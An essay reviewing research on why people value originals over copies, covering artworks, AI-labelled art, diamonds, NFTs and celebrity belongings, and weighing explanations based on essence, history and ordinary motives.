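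All these answers were about money, too. Adler (2023) argues that authenticity in the art market is a fiction that everyone has agreed on, and participants who know this convention could repeat it without believing it. Liao and colleagues raise the same worry, so they asked about artistic quality instead of price. In their first study, they questioned 286 visitors to an exhibition of Grayson Perry's tapestries at a country house in Leeds. Perry designed the tapestries on a computer, and computer-operated looms in Flanders wove each one in about five hours and made eight copies of it.

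Visitors rated the tapestries' artistic quality and how much they agreed with statements such as that each tapestry contained Perry's "true essence". For each extra point of agreement, the quality rating was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale. Visitors' ratings did not detectably depend on whether they thought the tapestries were unique, but the ratings of 199 Americans who answered the same questions online did.

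These results are only correlational. The researchers had planned to compare visitors who learned how the tapestries were made before rating them with visitors who learned it afterwards, but some people leafed back and forth through the questionnaire and the manipulation mostly failed. The correlation may arise because someone who loves a tapestry will agree with almost any flattering statement about the artist. Even so, visitors who had first read that machines did the weaving averaged 4.9 out of 7 on the statements about Perry's essence, aura and "very being". They seem to have thought that an artist can put himself into a work without touching it, which sounds more like authorship than physical contact.

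### Whether an artwork persists like a person

Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith later asked in *Are Artworks More Like People Than Artifacts?* (2014) whether a duplicate can *be* the original work after the original is gone. This question is about numerical identity, not price.

In their first study, as the Yale Daily News reported, 37 participants read about a man who poured plastic into a mould. The object later deteriorated, and a replacement was made from the same mould. Some participants were told that the object was a work of art, and others that it was a tool. They were less willing to say that the replacement continued the original when it was art, but more willing if the artist had made the replacement himself. It is curious that the maker mattered, since pouring plastic into an existing mould involves little creative performance. With so few participants, though, the result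 is only suggestive.

The second study was larger. Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* describes how 303 adults read about a painting called *Dawn*, which mould had damaged. The gallery hired another artist to duplicate it and then destroyed the original. Different participants read different accounts of how *Dawn* had come about:

| What varied | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
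| Contact | The artist painted it with his own hands over several weeks | An assistant painted it on his instructions |
| Creativity | He put a lot of thought into the design | A different artist had created the design |
| Attachment | He thought it one of his finest achievements | He thought it a sell-out piece for a hotel lobby |

Only the first of these had a strong effect. When the artist had painted *Dawn* himself, participants were more likely to deny that the duplicate was *Dawn*. Some wrote that a copy has no soul or that the artist's hands had never touched it.

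This seems to count against the achievement view, since designing a picture is surely a large part of the achievement, and who designed it made no clear difference. But the participants were judging which painting was *Dawn*, not which was more valuable. The woman in the ring example could accept that the duplicate is not her ring and still ask why that should matter. Several weeks of painting is also an achievement, so the story about the artist's own hands combined performance with contact, as the sculpture story did. In Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions*, Newman emphasized that the results concern how people think about the value of originals, not what really makes them valuable.

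### Handmade things

Kreuzbauer, King and Basu (2015) propose in *The Mind in the Object* that people value certain objects because a maker expressed something and the expression took physical form in that one object. They think this is the main mechanism, rather than performance or contact. For this to happen, the object must be symbolic, meaning that it represents something, and people must see the maker as controlling how the expression gets into the material.

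Their example is *Soda Can*, a marble sculpture by Robin Antar in the shape of an empty can. On their theory, carving by machine lowers the value of such sculptures only when the machine makes several of them from one creative act. Suppose Antar makes three different clay models and a machine carves each into its own marble block. The sculptures lose no value, because each carries its own expression. But if a machine carves three blocks from one model, the blocks share a single expression, and the theory predicts that people will value them less. If she carves three versions by hand from one model, as Rodin did with *The Thinker*, it predicts that people will value them fully, because each carving is a new act.

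This theory explains why an artist's own reproduction is worth more than an assistant's, without assuming that the artist's touch transfers anything to the canvas. It also explains why Perry's tapestries can keep their value despite being woven on looms, although the existence of eight copies of each should lower it. Kreuzbauer and colleagues ran six experiments that varied, among other things, whether an object was handmade or machine-made and whether its motif came from a person or from software. They found the predicted pattern for symbolic objects, but not for objects that people valued for their function or appearance. They also argue that uniqueness, scarcity, touch and creative performance cannot explain the pattern.

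Their account may not conflict with Dutton's. They object that creative performance also goes into functional things such as watches, where people should care only about how well the thing works. Yet they also mention that hand-made Swiss watches cost far more than quartz watches that keep better time. They could reply that an expensive watch is partly symbolic, but then it is no longer a clear counterexample to the performance view. Dutton also means more by "performance" than a display of skill. If it includes what the artist was trying to express, "materialized expression" seems to be a more precise version of the achievement view, and it gives people a reason to care about the particular object the act produced, which earlier versions did not.

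### Rembrandt in the scanner

Huang, Bridge and colleagues (2011), in *Human cortical activity evoked by the assignment of authenticity*, looked for effects of authenticity in the brain. They used portraits by Rembrandt and portraits that scholars no longer attribute to him. People viewed the portraits on a screen in a brain scanner and heard that each was either authentic or a copy. Some heard that a portrait was authentic and others heard that the same portrait was a copy, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from that of the picture.

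Parker (2014) reports in *Revealing Rembrandt* that when people heard "authentic", activity rose mildly in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area that responds to rewards from pleasant food to winning bets. "Copy" led to more activity in the frontopolar cortex, which is active when people weigh up alternative hypotheses. Participants said that when they heard "copy", they tried to work out what was wrong with the picture. The label had no direct effect on the visual areas, but activity in the visual and frontopolar areas tended to rise and fall together more closely when people heard "copy".

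Goodman would probably have liked this, because the label gave people a reason to look for a difference, and they seem to have looked. But they showed no sign of being able to tell the real Rembrandts from the others.

The study is much weaker evidence about *why* people prefer a genuine Rembrandt. A reward response could reflect admiration for Rembrandt's achievement, a belief that the painting carries his essence, or the thought of what it would fetch at auction. People in the scanner saw only digital images, even of the "authentic" portraits, so any effect of the label did not depend on being near something Rembrandt had touched.

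### The same picture by a person or a machine

Image generators have given psychologists a new way to vary a picture's stated maker without changing the picture. Researchers show people an image, say that either a person or an AI made it, and compare the ratings. If people value human achievement, they should rate the image lower when told that an AI made it. These experiments resemble the van Meegeren case more than the ring case, because they vary the kind of maker rather than which of two matching objects is the original.

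People judge an image less favourably, on average, when it is labelled as AI-made. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of experiments from 2017 to 2024. The AI label had a moderate negative effect on judgements of knowledge and meaning (26 studies), and small negative effects on emotion and valuation (27 studies) and on sensory judgements (only six studies). Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, explains that judgements of meaning include how profound and creative a work is and how much skill it took, while emotional judgements include beauty, awe and liking.

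If people value achievement, the label should matter most for skill and creativity, so this ordering gives the view some support. But it is not very surprising that people credit a machine with less skill when asked directly. The small effect on beauty and liking is more informative, because it suggests that beliefs about the maker slightly affect enjoyment. The effect on sensory judgements fits the view slightly less well. A lack of human achievement would not make colours less vivid, so the label may partly just put people off.

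Dolese (2026), in *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, argues, much like Dutton, that people value art by reconstructing the human performance behind it, and that they find no coherent performance to reconstruct in AI art. Her paper is theoretical, but a result in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* fits her argument. People valued works that they thought an artist had made with AI more than works by AI alone, but less than works by a person alone. They could have been giving credit in proportion to the human share of the work, but they could also have simply disliked AI and minded it less when it did only part of the work.

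Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, tried to separate some of these possibilities. All the paintings in their experiments were made by AI, including those presented as human work. Participants in China, mostly students, rated the paintings or chose between them. In the first experiment, 60 people rated the "human" paintings higher for creativity, beauty, refinement and liking. Another group had rated the same paintings without labels and found the two sets equally good.

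The second experiment tested the effect of perceived effort. The researchers told 60 people about SuperPainter, a fictional AI that had cost 500 million yuan to develop and took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture. Participants rated its work as more creative, beautiful and refined than that of an ordinary AI, but they did not like it significantly more, and they still put human work first. So perceived effort may raise the ratings somewhat. However, the experiment doesn't separate effort from skill, because people could have rated SuperPainter's pictures higher on the assumption that such an expensive system is better. Participants also ranked the human artists' effort above SuperPainter's, so effort could still account for the remaining gap between their work and SuperPainter's.

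In the third experiment, 120 people chose between paintings by an illustration company's employees and paintings by an AI. Some had read that the company might buy the AI to make its artists' work easier, others that it might use the AI to replace them. Those who read about replacement chose the AI's paintings less often, so hostility to AI, or sympathy for the artists, can affect such judgements. These feelings can't easily explain the whole preference for human paintings, since the other group also favoured them. But the participants believed they were helping to evaluate the system, and some may have been trying to protect the artists' jobs as much as judging the pictures.

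A further experiment limits the hostility explanation. When 102 people rated possible uses for new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin, their ratings did not differ significantly depending on whether they thought a person or an AI had suggested the use. The statistical evidence for "no difference" was reasonable for usefulness and weak for novelty. If people marked down everything that came from an AI, they should have done so here too. Perhaps they care only whether a use for resin would work, not who thought of it, which is roughly what Kreuzbauer and colleagues say about functional objects.

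The label effect also varies. By Dolan's account of de Rooij's analysis, it was stronger in older participants and in online experiments, and it nearly disappeared in some settings. De Rooij adds that many studies presented AI as an artist working alone, which may have provoked people and is seldom how artists use it. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues, in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, suspect that findings conflict partly because only some experiments have people compare works. If the effect came from a stable respect for human achievement, it probably would not depend so much on the setting, although people may think about achievement only when prompted.

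Another reason for caution is that AI models also favour writing labelled as human. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) had 556 people and 13 AI models evaluate literary passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions generated by GPT-4, sometimes with the labels swapped. The people favoured passages labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points, and the models favoured them by 34.3. Haverals suggests that the models absorbed the human bias in training. If so, a label effect can come from having learned that "AI-generated" is disparaging, without any admiration for what an author achieved. This could be true of some of the human participants as well.

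Outside experiments, pictures often lack a reliable label, so people have to guess who made them. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed a public online test in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or an AI, then named their favourite. Among the 9,152 people who did both, people were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human if it was their favourite, after adjusting for how human it looked to everyone and how often each person answered "human". The difference was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites. It was 25 points among people with the lowest opinion of AI art and 17 among those with the highest, so it does not depend on hostility to AI.

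Overall, 38 per cent of these people had an AI-made favourite that they thought was by a human. If they were admiring an achievement, nobody had accomplished it in the way they imagined, just as Vermeer never painted the "Vermeer" that Bredius admired. Perhaps people who are moved by a picture infer that somebody meant something by it. They may also enjoy a picture more because they already believe that a person made it. We can't separate these explanations using this test, because people named their favourites last. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before saying who had written them. With each extra point for quality on a seven-point scale, people were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a human wrote the poem. This fits the idea that people infer a human author from quality, though they may well have suspected who the author was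 before rating the poem.

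## The view that ordinary motives explain it

Someone may buy an original Warhol because she expects it to resell for more than a copy would. She need not care what Warhol achieved or believe that anything of him got into the canvas. Sceptics about essences think ordinary motives like this explain the preference for originals in every case. People like things that are scarce, can be resold, impress others or remind them of someone, and they respect ownership.

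The view is attractive because nobody doubts that people have these motives. But a sceptic with five motives to choose from can almost always find one that explains, after the fact, why people value an object, so it matters what each motive predicts.

### Resale price

If people prefer originals because originals sell for more, the preference should disappear when nobody can sell the object. It should also depend on whatever raises the price, even when that has little to do with the object itself.

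Dan Flavin's sculptures fit this well. Flavin made them from ordinary fluorescent tubes, and each comes with a certificate, as Adler (2023) explains in *Artificial Authenticity*. An owner can replace lost tubes, as she would have to anyway when they burned out, but without the certificate she has only ordinary light bulbs. Stephen Susman, a lawyer, bought a 1964 Flavin in 1992 and later lost the certificate. In 2006 Christie's refused to sell the work and told him it was worthless without one. He sued after the Flavin estate refused to issue a replacement, and the parties settled. Adler is fairly sure that the sculpture now hangs in the Yale University Art Gallery as a real Flavin.

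After Susman lost the certificate, his tubes had the same past as before, and presumably the same essence, if they had one, but he could no longer sell them. Someone who favours the historical explanation could fairly answer that the certificate is the real original here, since it is what connects the work to Flavin. But it would be strange to pay millions for a certificate if other people had not agreed to care about it.

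Adler calls this kind of agreement the norm of authenticity, and she argues that it came to govern digital tokens too. A non-fungible token, or NFT, is a unique entry on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) that points to something, often an image. In March 2021 Christie's sold an NFT of a work by the digital artist Beeple for $69 million. The buyer of an NFT typically gets neither the image, which anyone can download, nor the copyright. By June 2022 NFT sales had fallen to a twelve-month low. This is roughly what we'd expect if people were buying mainly to resell, because little supports the price once they doubt that others will buy.

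But if everyone wants a thing only because others want it, we still don't know why they settled on originals rather than copies. The sceptic can point to banknotes, which people accept because other people accept them. A convention like that can last a long time without anybody wanting the paper, as long as it uses something that is hard to make more of and easy to agree on, as documented originals are. This answer seems good enough for Flavin's certificates. It explains much less about wedding rings, which most owners have no plans to sell. It also doesn't explain how the convention began, since somebody presumably wanted pictures by a particular painter before dealers could make money from them.

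Adler doesn't think money and status are the whole explanation either. She believes people also long for contact with the artist and the past. After a thief took the *Mona Lisa* from the Louvre in 1911, thousands of people queued to look at the empty space on the wall. Some of them must have been curious about a famous crime, but others brought flowers, and nobody could have hoped to profit.

### Scarcity and status

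Newman and Bloom's two bridge paintings were both one of a kind, yet people valued the copy less. If scarcity were what mattered, they should have valued the two about equally. The sceptic can reply that what counts is how many more somebody could make, since the machine can make another duplicate ring but not another ring that was at the wedding. This is true, but every paper clip also has a past that no other paper clip shares, and nobody competes for it, because scarcity raises the price only of things people already want.

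Status should matter most when other people can see the object and know what it is. *Curious afterlives* (Tarlow, 2016) describes the trade in the remains of executed criminals, where owning part of a famous body improved a collector's reputation. Henry Wellcome owned parts of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and the murderer William Burke. The rope used to hang the murderer William Corder in 1828 sold for up to a guinea an inch.

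An inch of that rope presumably looked much like an inch of any other, so it could impress only people who believed the story and cared about it. Like resale price, status therefore explains why another collector joins in, but not why the rope impressed anyone in the first place. Tarlow herself writes of a contagious glamour that came from the criminal, which sounds more like the essence explanation.

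### Mined and laboratory-grown diamonds

In the diamond market, something close to a copy of a scarce thing has become cheap. Factories now grow diamonds in weeks, whereas natural ones took a billion years or more to form underground. The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges*, which reports an investigation by the product-review site Wirecutter, puts factory output of jewellery-quality stones at about 6 million carats in 2020 and more than 60 million in 2025. In 2026 a one-carat laboratory-grown diamond cost $792 on average at retail, and an equivalent mined one cost $4,661, nearly six times as much.

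Marsh and Hick cite an earlier form of this gap as a sign that people put more value on whatever seems to be the essential, naturally occurring version of a thing. A sceptic can point to the fall in mined diamond prices, which *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms* (Randall, 2026) puts at 51 per cent from their post-pandemic peak. More than half of the American couples who got engaged in 2025 chose a laboratory-grown stone, according to the wedding magazine The Knot. If most buyers had believed that a mined diamond contains something no factory can supply, cheap substitutes should not have drawn away so many of them or lowered prices so far.

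The status attached to large diamonds seems to have changed as well. SBS News' *Welcome to the era of the 'very affordable' diamond* (2026) reports that a bigger stone used to mean more prestige, but ring owners on social media now ask whether theirs looks too big. This makes sense if a big stone no longer shows that somebody spent a lot of money.

Some people still pay six times as much for a mined diamond, though. They may want the rarer stone, or one that is a billion years old. In 2024 Axios' *Rings get bigger as lab-grown diamonds catch up to naturals* described about half of buyers as still preferring a natural stone, perhaps with "romantic flaws". Buyers may also be thinking of resale, since laboratory-grown stones have lost far more of their value than mined ones (96 per cent at wholesale since 2020). Prices don't show which of these motives buyers have. They also depend on mining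 costs, so a sixfold gap does not mean that the average person values mined stones six times as highly.

Diamonds are an imperfect test. Mined and lab-grown stones are both real diamond, but they are not perfect duplicates, and the differences between them are well understood scientifically, as JCK's *9 Key Differences Between Natural and Lab-Grown Diamonds* (2026) points out for the jewellery trade. More importantly, a shopper has no history with either stone. She is choosing a kind of diamond, much as Putnam's ring owners wanted real gold, and may not care which mined diamond she gets.

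### Reminders and ownership

Resale and status can't easily explain why parents keep a child's drawings, but memory can. *The repair shop of memory* (McCarroll and Kirby, 2023) discusses a BBC programme in which people bring treasured objects that are falling apart to expert craftspeople. The objects hold memories for their owners, though the memories may have faded as the objects aged. If people value such objects for the memories, they should find it easier to part with them once the memories are preserved elsewhere.

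Ordinary motives partly explain it. *Donate possessions, not your memories* reports that people were more willing to give away sentimental things they no longer needed if researchers encouraged them to take a photo first. This is decent evidence that preserving memories is one of the motives. But someone who becomes more willing to part with old baby clothes may still care which of two identical rings they get.

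The duplicate ring ought to be a better reminder than any photograph, since it has the same scratch in the same place. If the woman only wanted a reminder, either ring would do. The sceptic can reply that reminders work by association, and because the woman knows the duplicate came out of a machine, it may make her think of the machine. Hood considers a cynic who explains the appeal of Elvis's cup as nothing more than associative learning. He allows that associations may play a part, but he thinks contagion is also involved and explains why collectors don't want their celebrity keepsakes washed. The cynic could say that collectors worry about what the next buyer will pay, and experimenters have since tested market demand directly against contact with the celebrity as an explanation.

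The appeal to association does rescue the reminder explanation, but it also brings it very close to the historical explanation. The woman now responds differently to two matching rings because of what she knows about where each has been. Similarly, Grayson and Shulman (2000) conclude from two studies in *Indexicality and the verification function of irreplaceable possessions* that irreplaceable possessions let people verify moments from their own past. The ring was at the wedding, so it is evidence as well as a reminder. (The duplicate's scratch is evidence too, but only because the machine copied a ring that was there.) None of this requires an essence, but it does require people to care about an object's history, which the sceptic had hoped to avoid assuming.

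Respect for ownership explains why the woman would be angry if a jeweller kept her ring and handed her the duplicate. *Identical but not interchangeable* (2016) reports that even preschoolers think the victim of a theft may take back her own things but not identical things belonging to the thief. However, ownership gives no reason to prefer the original when someone owns both objects or neither. If the operator gave the woman both rings and she could later save only one from a fire, she would presumably save the one she was married in. Some people told Bertamini and Blakemore that they would not consider a perfect print of a beloved painting at any price, though they did not own the painting.

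### Whether anyone believes in the perfect copy

Sceptics can also argue that participants in the experiments may not believe researchers who tell them a copy is perfect, because copies outside the laboratory are usually worse and people who sell fakes usually lie. In June 2022 the FBI seized 25 supposed Basquiats, which would have been worth about $100 million if real, from the Orlando Museum of Art. Wirecutter's reporter bought a $144 diamond on AliExpress that the Gemological Institute of America found nearly flawless, and a $150 one on TikTok that the institute rejected for poor polish. Even a copy that passes every test today may fail a later one. Adler mentions a fifteenth-century copy of a work by Rogier van der Weyden that scholars could not distinguish from the original with certainty without technology.

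Someone who always takes the documented original will rarely go wrong, and she doesn't have to check. She may well follow the same rule when filling in a questionnaire.

When participants only have to choose between an original and a copy, a little doubt about the copy can produce a large effect. Suppose a woman would value a perfect copy as much as the original, but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that this copy has a hidden flaw that would make it worthless to her. The copy is then worth 95 per cent as much to her as the original, so she picks the original every time. If everyone reasons like this, an experimenter who counts choices will find a unanimous preference for the original, while one who asks for prices will find a discount of only about 5 per cent. If people want the copy at half price, they have either much more serious doubts or some other reason to prefer the original.

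A few existing results are evidence against the idea that people prefer originals because they generally distrust copies. The children who were horrified by the idea of taking a copy of their own attachment object were happy to take a copy of the experimenter's toy, according to The Psychologist. This is not decisive, because a child loses nothing if the copy of a stranger's toy is slightly wrong. Distrust also cannot easily explain why people in the moulded-plastic study covered by Yale Daily News treated art and tools differently, though they were not asked which object they wanted.

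A better experiment would let participants check for themselves that the original and the substitute are indistinguishable. The researchers could use two pens from the same batch, one of which somebody famous had used for years without leaving a visible mark. They would shuffle the pens and pay participants to tell them apart by any test they liked. Participants who did no better than chance would then learn which pen was which, say what they would pay for each, and estimate how likely it was that the substitute was worse in some way. The researchers could promise compensation to anyone who ever found a flaw, and run the same procedure with two pens that nobody famous had touched. If caution is the explanation, the discount on the substitute should be small, vanish among people who report no doubts, and be about the same for both pairs. Participants would also have to agree never to sell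 the pen, to rule out resale value as the explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

For a 2011 exhibition, the Whitney Museum in New York wanted to show *Untitled* (2006), a neon sculpture by Glenn Ligon that belonged to the Tate in London and ran on British voltage. With Ligon's agreement, the Brooklyn firm that had fabricated the sculpture made another one. Adler says that the Whitney displayed the new one under the original title and date, as a loan from the Tate, and that only the words "exhibition copy" in the wall text identified it as a duplicate. Visitors who missed those words presumably reacted as they would have to the original. All three explanations predict this, because people can only respond to what they believe. Their predictions differ on whether people who hear the whole story will think that those visitors missed something.

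The table therefore shows how people who know all the facts of each case should be expected to judge it, even where the owner does not know them. The essence and historical explanations predict different judgements only for the sterilised object.

| Case | Hidden essence | History | Ordinary motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner can never resell the object | The original is still better | The original is still better | The preference weakens, and disappears if price was the only motive |
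| Someone has sterilised it | It loses value, if the essence came from touch | It keeps its value | It keeps its value, unless buyers would pay less or it no longer reminds the owner of anyone |
| Nobody in the story knows its history | It is still special | It is still special | It is worth no more than a copy |
| Someone has secretly swapped it for a perfect duplicate | The owner has lost something | The owner has lost something | The swap violated her ownership, but she is otherwise no worse off unless someone finds out |

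## Does value pass through physical contact?

Sterilising an object doesn't change its history. So if people want a film star's sweater less after a thorough cleaning, they must have valued something besides its history. The obvious suggestion is that they thought something of the star had passed into the wool. Psychologists have run this experiment, but the idea behind it came from anthropology.

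### Frazer's law and the laundered shirt

In *The Golden Bough* (1890), the anthropologist James Frazer proposed that two principles lay behind magic. One is that like produces like. The other, the law of contagion, is that things that have once been in contact "continue to act on each other at a distance" (quoted in *A cognitive account of manipulative sympathetic magic*). Frazer and others used the law of contagion to explain practices in societies they called primitive. *Contamination without contact* (Stavrova et al., 2016) mentions people who ate an animal to acquire its properties and people who attached a lock of their own hair to a piece of land to claim it.

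Much later, the psychologists Paul Rozin and Carol Nemeroff noticed similar reactions in Americans. *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff, 1986) reported that people no longer wanted a drink after a sterilised cockroach had touched it, and did not want to wear a laundered shirt that someone they disliked had worn. The cockroach could not have passed on an infection, and washing should have removed anything left on the shirt, so people seemed to be avoiding something that cleaning does not remove. A brief touch seems to be enough, and the effect usually seems to last. *Operation of the sympathetic magical law of contagion in interpersonal attitudes* (Rozin, Nemeroff and colleagues, 1989) also found signs that people believe in backward contagion, in which doing something to a person's bodily residues can affect that person.

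The habit may come from concern about germs. Kim and Kim (2011), in *A proximity effect in adults' contamination intuitions*, raise the possibility that people extend what they know about real contamination to cases where it doesn't apply. This would explain the cockroach well, and perhaps the shirt, but not why people sometimes want a garment that somebody else has touched. Chan, Jin and colleagues, in *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, mention one study in which shoppers thought less of clothes that other people had touched, and another in which they thought more of clothes that an attractive salesperson of the opposite sex had touched.

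A sceptic can say that all this is association. *Head versus heart* imagines a new sweater with the words "convicted murderer" on the label inside the neck. Someone might hate wearing it just because of what the words bring to mind, even though no murderer has been near it, and a disliked person's shirt could work in the same way. The paper also notes that participants admit to such feelings surprisingly readily, as if they sensed that they were allowed to. Someone may therefore feel strongly about not wearing the shirt without believing that anything has passed into it.

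### Hugs, handshakes and a stranger's gloves

In *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011) compared contagion with two ordinary motives, association and market demand. They concluded that demand plays a role but contagion is the critical factor. Chan's team plans to repeat two of the three experiments, describes them in detail, and has calculated effect sizes missing from the original paper.

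For the first experiment, Newman and colleagues recruited 245 people through an online database at Yale and kept 217 of them. Each participant had to name a living person who was incredibly moral, incredibly immoral, or moral at some times and immoral at others. Some had to name a celebrity and others somebody they knew. They then answered questions about a sweater, a wristwatch and a pair of gloves belonging to such a person, on scales from 1 to 9:

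- For the object's value, the researchers asked how much participants would like to own it, how likely they would be to buy it, and whether it was worth keeping.
- For contagion, they asked how much participants would like to hug the person or shake their hand, and how much they would like to hold the object.
- For market demand, they asked whether some people would pay for the object and whether others would be impressed to learn that the participant owned it.

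The researchers report their results as F values, which compare the differences between groups with the variation in answers within each group. A large F means that chance is unlikely to explain the differences. The effect size η² (eta squared) is roughly the share of the variation in answers associated with the factor the researchers changed.

Participants valued belongings more when the owner was moral (F = 29.48, η² = 0.22) and, to a smaller extent, when the owner was a celebrity (F = 11.42, η² = 0.05). Moral character also had a large effect on the wish for contact (F = 66.55, η² = 0.39), and fame had an even larger effect on perceived demand (F = 328.06, η² = 0.61). Apart from some small interactions, fame did not affect the wish for contact and moral character did not affect perceived demand. Newman and colleagues inferred that fame makes belongings valuable because other people want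 them, while goodness makes them valuable because people want contact with the owner.

This seems right about fame, but the questions about contact are a strange measure of contagion, because people may want to hug someone they like without expecting anything to rub off. The researchers also asked participants how much they liked the person, as a measure of association, and concluded that associations "do not appear to play a significant role". Yet Chan and colleagues report that liking was higher for celebrities and for moral people, with no interaction between fame and morality, which is the same pattern as in the value ratings. A further analysis tested whether the other measures explained the effect on value, and found weak effects or none. So the experiment gives little reason to prefer contagion to simple liking as an explanation.

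Newman and colleagues also argued against association on the grounds that, if it were the full explanation, the belongings of hated people should be worthless. Those of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, sold for around $190,000. But a few keen bidders are enough to raise an auction price, and they may admire Kaczynski, collect crime memorabilia or hope to resell. The price therefore doesn't show whether most people would pay anything for his things. The sale is also hard to explain by contagion, since Kaczynski presumably touched his belongings.

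### A sweater in an unopened box

The second experiment, with 455 people, is better evidence because the researchers varied contact instead of asking who people would like to hug. Participants named a living person, either a celebrity they admired and would be excited to meet or someone they considered evil, such as a mass murderer or a fanatical leader. They then imagined finding that person's sweater on eBay. They rated how pleasant it would be to wear, and how willing they would be to buy it compared with an identical used sweater in the same condition that the person had never owned. This comparison is close to a choice between an original and a duplicate.

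Some participants then read that the sweater was one of the celebrity's favourites and that the celebrity wore it often. Others read that the celebrity never wore it or even opened the box it came in. The rest read nothing about contact, only that demand for the celebrity's belongings was either high, making the sweater easy to resell, or very low. Everybody then answered the same questions again. The table gives the effects as Chan and colleagues list them.

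| What the researchers raised | What people rated | Admired celebrity | Despised person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Willingness to buy | Higher (F = 17.43, η² = 0.13) | Lower, but weakly (F = 2.69, η² = 0.02) |
| Contact | Pleasantness of wearing | Higher (F = 12.46, η² = 0.10) | Lower (F = 12.26, η² = 0.10) |
| Demand | Willingness to buy | Higher (F = 8.35, η² = 0.06) | Higher (F = 21.24, η² = 0.16) |

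People were more willing to buy an object if they could resell it, whoever had owned it, as a sceptic who explains the value by market demand would expect. But physical contact made people more willing to buy an admired owner's belongings and less willing to buy a despised owner's, and demand alone can't explain that difference.

Contact clearly affected willingness to buy a sweater from an admired celebrity, but for despised people the effect was weak enough to be chance (F = 2.69). People may have been so unwilling to buy a murderer's sweater that their ratings had little room to fall. The table may also contain an error. Each F comes with a second number that reflects how many people the comparison covers. This number is 219 for the whole contact half of the experiment and 111 for admired celebrities, so it should be 108 for despised people, as it is for the pleasantness ratings. But the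 table prints 118 beside the weak result and 108 beside the strong result for demand. If figures were swapped, contact may have mattered more to buyers of a despised person's sweater than the 2.69 indicates. The pleasantness ratings don't have this problem, and they show that people found the sweater less pleasant to wear if the despised person had worn it.

The experiment is good evidence that people care whether the celebrity wore the sweater, but it doesn't separate contagion from history. A sweater that a singer wore for years was part of her life, so somebody who cares only about an object's past would also prefer it to one that stayed in its box. The same person could easily recoil from a sweater because a killer used to wear it. The researchers also described the worn sweater as a *favourite*, so participants may have valued it partly because the celebrity did.

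The third experiment used priming, which means trying to activate an idea in people's minds indirectly to see whether this changes their later answers. Its effects were much weaker, and attempts to repeat priming experiments in social psychology have mostly failed, so it is weak evidence.

### Kennedy's forks and Madoff's

The evidence so far concerns imaginary purchases. Newman and Bloom (2014) studied real ones in *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, using results from three estate auctions. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity*, they had prices for 1,297 items connected with John F. Kennedy, 288 with Marilyn Monroe and 489 with the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

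Auction houses don't usually know what an owner touched. Newman and Bloom therefore asked three people who did not know the hypothesis to rate, from 1 to 8, how much contact each item would have had with its owner, assuming bidders would guess similarly. Kennedy, for example, would have handled a fork often and a wall decoration rarely. The researchers then compared the ratings with how far each item's price exceeded the auction house's estimate. Among items that had belonged to Kennedy or Monroe, those with more expected contact sold for further above their estimates. Madoff's items showed a slight trend the other way.

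Comparing prices with the auctioneers' estimates was sensible because a diamond bracelet costs more than a fork whoever owned it. But auctioneers may underestimate personal items in general, in which case forks and sweaters would beat their estimates for reasons unrelated to touch. If so, the personal items in the Madoff sale should also have done well. They did slightly badly, but such a slight trend is only weak evidence against this explanation.

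However, the things people touch most also tend to reveal the most about how they lived. Kennedy's fork brings to mind Kennedy eating dinner more vividly than a picture from his hallway does, and a buyer who wants a reminder or a piece of his daily life would pay extra for it. The same buyer might avoid Madoff's fork because she doesn't want to think of him every time she eats. The auction results are therefore compatible with contagion, history and association. They mainly show that people act on the preference when real money is at stake.

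Contact did not predict prices above $10,000. Smithsonian magazine suggests that people stop thinking magically when they make serious investments, which may be true. But most of these items were jewellery, and nearly all jewellery touches its owner's skin. If the raters gave most of these items similar contact scores, any effect on price would have been hard to detect.

### Sterilising the sweater

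To test the explanation more directly, Newman and Bloom asked volunteers (435 of them, according to Smithsonian magazine) what they would bid for a famous person's sweater. Some imagined the sweater of someone they admired, and others that of someone they despised. Some were told that the sweater had since been sterilised. In other versions, handlers had moved it to the auction house, or the buyer could never resell it.

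For an admired celebrity's sweater, sterilising lowered bids by 14.5 per cent and the resale ban lowered them by 8.9 per cent, while moving the sweater barely changed them. For a despised person's sweater, sterilising raised bids by 17.2 per cent and moving it raised them by 9.4 per cent. The resale ban had much the same effect in both cases.

This is the best evidence that contact itself matters. If people thought that sterilising damages wool, they should have valued both sweaters less, and if they preferred clean clothes, they should have valued both more. A purely historical explanation also does not predict that the admired celebrity's sweater would lose value, because sterilising a sweater does not change who wore it or where.

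Participants may have bid less for the sterilised sweater because they expected other collectors to want it unwashed. The resale ban was meant to address resale value, but each participant apparently heard about only one change, so nobody bid on a sweater that was both sterilised and impossible to resell. If sterilising still lowered bids when resale was banned, resale value could not be the reason.

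Suppose a fan would bid $100 for a celebrity's sweater and $20 for an ordinary one, an $80 premium for the connection with the celebrity. Sterilising the celebrity's sweater lowers her bid to $85.50. She would still pay $65.50 more than for an ordinary sweater, which is over four-fifths of the premium. Even if a resale ban lowers her bid by a further $8.90, most of the premium remains. These starting prices are made up, and a smaller share would remain if she valued the ordinary sweater more. But unless her premium was small to begin with, neither touch nor resale seems to account for most of it.

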